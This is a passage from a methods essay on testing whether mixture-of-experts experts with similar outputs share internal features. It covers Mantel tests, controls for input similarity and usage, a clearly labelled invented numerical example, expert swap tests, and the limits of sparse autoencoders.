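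Researchers could also use a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder that reconstructs two sets of activations from one list of features and so shows which features both sets use. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) applies the method to whole models, but it could also be applied to two experts' outputs on the same tokens. The paper's version designates some features as shared in advance and gives them the same decoder direction in both models. A test of whether experts share features would have to leave this out, because it assumes that some features are shared.

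The researchers should confirm that these scores can detect a known match before relying on any of them. They could copy a quarter of one expert's neurons into another, shuffle the order, and check that the scores rise.

### Correlating the scores

The main result would be the correlation between output similarity and each kind of feature overlap across the 2,016 pairs. An ordinary significance test would treat these pairs as independent observations, but each expert appears in 63 of them. One unusual expert could produce 63 low values in both sets of scores and create a correlation by itself. *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities* (2013) explains that the usual t test doesn't apply to such data, so researchers shuffle the labels instead.

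A Mantel test uses two tables, each with one row and one column per expert. One table holds the output similarities and the other holds the feature overlaps. The test calculates the correlation between the tables, then shuffles the expert labels in one table, moving each expert's row and column together, and calculates the correlation again. *Dismantling the Mantel tests* (2011) describes repeating this many times and comparing the real correlation with the shuffled ones. If 49 of 9,999 shuffles give a correlation at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (49 + 1) / (9,999 + 1), or 0.005.

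A partial Mantel test also controls for a third table. *Approaches to biological species delimitation based on genetic and spatial dissimilarity* (2024) discusses an example in which biologists used it to test whether genetic differences between two groups of trumpet daffodils were larger than the distance between the plants would explain. For experts, the third table would hold the similarity between the inputs that the router sends to the two experts in each pair.

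*Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) cites work showing that Mantel tests can miss real relationships and can also produce too many false positives. In the partial test, shuffling the output table also destroys its link with input similarity, so the shuffled tables differ from the real one in more ways than intended. Researchers can reduce this problem by removing the part of output similarity that input similarity predicts, then shuffling the labels of what remains.

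A correlation over all pairs may also be a poor guide to the few pairs an engineer would merge. In *BASE* (2026), the outputs of experts chosen for the same token had an average absolute cosine of 0.040 to 0.045 in three models, including Qwen3-30B-A3B. Unrelated vectors with 2,048 entries would average about 0.018, so most pairs have little output similarity for features to explain. It would also help to find the expert whose outputs are most similar to each expert's and check whether it also has the most similar features. By chance, the two would match for about one of the 64 experts.

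### The controls

Experts that receive similar tokens may develop both similar outputs and similar features, so input similarity is the most important variable to control for. Researchers could measure it by comparing the experts' average input vectors and the main directions in which each expert's inputs vary.

Usage matters because a heavily used expert provides more data and has more chances to dominate a feature. Zhou and colleagues checked how usage affected their finding that experts with many neurons important to one kind of text tend to receive more of that text. The median correlations in their six models ranged from 0.37 to 0.67, but only from 0.16 to 0.38 after they divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert processed. The relationship remained, but much of its apparent strength depended on usage. The proposed test could use the same number of tokens from each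 expert and include usage differences as another table in the analysis.

Subtracting the layer's average expert output on each token removes the component common to all experts from the output scores. The feature-overlap score should give more weight to a feature that only two experts use than to one that nearly all of them use.

Untrained experts show how much similarity the architecture and inputs produce without learning, but the result can depend on how researchers create them. In the third block of layers, Cui and colleagues couldn't use CKA to distinguish trained networks from noisy ones, but all 50 trained pairs scored clearly higher than networks whose weights they had shuffled within each layer. It would be safest to use both kinds of random expert and report the results separately.

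Testing on a second kind of text helps separate features that only happen to occur together in the first. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, Ali, Bibi and colleagues (2026) used sample text to choose which half of OLMoE's experts to remove. Switching from general text to mathematics problems changed 35% of the choices, while a new sample of general text changed only 6%. Format matters too. Zhou and colleagues found that the important neurons for multiple-choice and written-answer versions of the same subject overlapped by 35% on average, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. The second text should therefore differ in both subject and format. The strictest test would measure output similarity on one text and feature overlap on the other.

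The last control is for training history. *DeRS* (2025) reports that the weights of upcycled experts remain extremely similar to those of the original dense network. A strong correlation in an upcycled model might therefore only show that some experts have changed less than others. Researchers could subtract the dense network's outputs and weights from each expert's, then test whether the changes in outputs are related to the changes in weights. Better still, they could train two small models that differ only in whether the experts start as copies or from random weights.

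### An invented example

Suppose the researchers test one OLMoE layer and find a correlation of 0.45 between output similarity and feature overlap (all numbers in this example are invented). Output similarity would then explain about 20% of the variation in feature overlap, which looks like good support for the assumption.

But input similarity has a correlation of 0.7 with output similarity and 0.6 with feature overlap. The partial correlation, which removes the part that input similarity predicts, is

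(0.45 − 0.7 × 0.6) / √[(1 − 0.7²)(1 − 0.6²)] = 0.03 / 0.57 ≈ 0.05

Controlling for input similarity removes almost all of the original correlation between output similarity and feature overlap. Input similarity alone explains 36.0% of the variation in feature overlap, and adding output similarity raises this to 36.2%. A researcher looking for experts with related features would do better to compare the experts' inputs than their outputs.

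An ordinary test that treats the 2,016 pairs as independent would still give the partial correlation a p-value of about 0.02, which many researchers would report as significant. If 1,900 of 9,999 shuffles gave a partial correlation at least as far from zero, the correct p-value would be 0.19.

The correction works only if the researchers measure input similarity accurately. If half of the variation in their measurements were noise, the correlations of 0.7 and 0.6 would appear as about 0.49 and 0.42, and the partial correlation would be 0.31 instead of 0.05. They would then mistake the effect of inputs for evidence that the assumption holds. To check for such noise, they could measure input similarity separately on two halves of the text and see how well the results agree. Alpman used a similar split-half correction when comparing models.

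Experts with similar outputs could still share features even if the partial correlation is near zero, because they may have learned the same features from receiving similar tokens. In that case, output similarity would still be a rough guide to shared features, but it would add almost no information beyond input similarity.

### Swapping the experts

The swap test should use text that was not used in the scoring. For each token that the router sends to expert A but not to expert B, researchers would run B instead and measure the change in next-token loss. They would then run A on B's tokens in the same way. B should use A's gate value unchanged, because rescaling gate values could easily hide the effect of a swap. Ali and colleagues found that rescaling the remaining gate values after removing experts lowered the accuracy of OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite by 0.8 to 8.5 points.

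Similarity in the layer's total output is a poor measure of success. *HDA-MoE* (2026) replaced lower-ranked experts with ones that had narrowly missed selection, found an average cosine of 0.949 between the layer's outputs before and after, and concluded that such experts are highly substitutable. But suppose eight experts have perpendicular outputs of equal length and the average gate values that Zhuo and colleagues measured in layer 30 of Qwen3-30B-A3B. Replacing the eighth expert with a completely unrelated one would still leave a cosine of about 0.96, because the other seven haven't changed.

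Real models show the same effect. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) examined tokens whose selected experts changed when two models were merged. Even the most similar pair of newly selected and dropped experts had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 between their outputs, but the layer's total outputs had average cosine similarities of 0.90 to 0.98.

Next-token loss is a better measure, but it needs two comparisons. One is a random substitute that matches B in usage and typical output length. The other is A's average output, a constant vector that contains no information about the current token. A constant can seem like an adequate substitute on an easy test. Ali and colleagues tested an existing pruning method that replaces experts with their average outputs. With a quarter of the experts replaced, three models kept 92% to 97% of their multiple-choice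 accuracy, but only 5% to 65% of their score on GSM8K's mathematics problems.

The researchers could express the result as the share of A's token-specific contribution that B recovers:

R = (L_constant − L_B) / (L_constant − L_A)

where L is the loss with each version in place. If the losses are 2.30 with A, 2.34 with the constant and 2.32 with B, then R is 0.5. A value of 1 means that B works as well as A, and a negative value means that it does worse than the constant.

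The ratio is unreliable if replacing A with a constant barely changes the loss, as is likely in most OLMoE layers. The last layer is the safest choice, since Engmann and colleagues found that removing one expert moved the running state 41 times as far there as in the first layer. Testing the last layer also takes little compute, because no later layers need recalculating. The researchers can run all 64 experts once on each token, save the outputs, and recombine them for every swap.

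### Limits of autoencoders and automatic labels

The test depends on the features being real, and sparse autoencoders don't always find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders with about 131,000 entries each on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting weights. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. With a separate autoencoder for each expert, even two identical experts might seem to have mostly different features. Using one autoencoder for the whole layer avoids this problem, but researchers should still repeat the analysis with several sets of starting weights.

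Smaller autoencoders learn more consistent features. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 92% of features reappeared when an autoencoder with 512 entries was retrained from a different starting point, compared with 87% for 4,096 entries and 54% for 32,768. But a small autoencoder may combine the narrow features that distinguish one expert from another, which would make the experts look more alike than they are.

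Researchers could keep only the features that reappear across autoencoders. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) offers a strict rule, under which two features match only if the cosine similarity is above 0.7 for both their reading directions and their writing directions. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features carry most of the information relevant to predictions, while unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface patterns. However, experts may specialise in these patterns, so removing the unstable features could hide real differences between experts. Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable features can come from a small subspace that different autoencoders recover but divide up differently. Comparing groups of features might therefore work even when comparing individual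 features fails.

Automatic labels are a weaker measure. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that features from randomly initialised models often received label scores similar to those from trained models. A high label score therefore doesn't prove that a model learned the feature or uses it. Labels can also combine unrelated functions. Zhuo and colleagues' method labelled one expert "coding algorithms and musculoskeletal fitness", and a comparison of labels might match it with a coding expert, a fitness expert or neither. Labels are useful for describing pairs that other scores have identified, but they shouldn't determine the overlap scores.

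Neuron matching avoids both problems, though it can miss features that experts build from different combinations of neurons. If triggers, neurons and transferred probes all led to the same conclusion, the choice of measure would matter much less.

### What the results would mean

The table assumes that the scores detected the planted copies and that the researchers compared every result with its controls.

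| Output similarity and feature overlap | Swaps between experts with similar outputs | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly related on both texts, in models trained from random weights | Better than random swaps in both directions | Supports the assumption |
| Unrelated | Better than random swaps on both texts | Supports only the inference from similar outputs to similar functions |
| Unrelated | Better on the first text only | Counts against the assumption: the outputs agreed only on the sample |
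| Unrelated | No better than random swaps | Counts against the assumption |
| Related only through the words that experts promote | Better than random swaps | Supports similar functions, but not shared triggers or neurons |
| Related only in upcycled models | Better only in upcycled models | Supports the assumption only for experts with a common origin |
| Clearly related | No better than random swaps | Suggests that the experts have features in common but use them differently |

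Researchers can conclude that output similarity and feature similarity are unrelated only if the margin of error is narrow. A partial correlation of 0.05 with a plausible range of −0.15 to 0.25 would leave the question open, and the researchers would need to test more layers and models.
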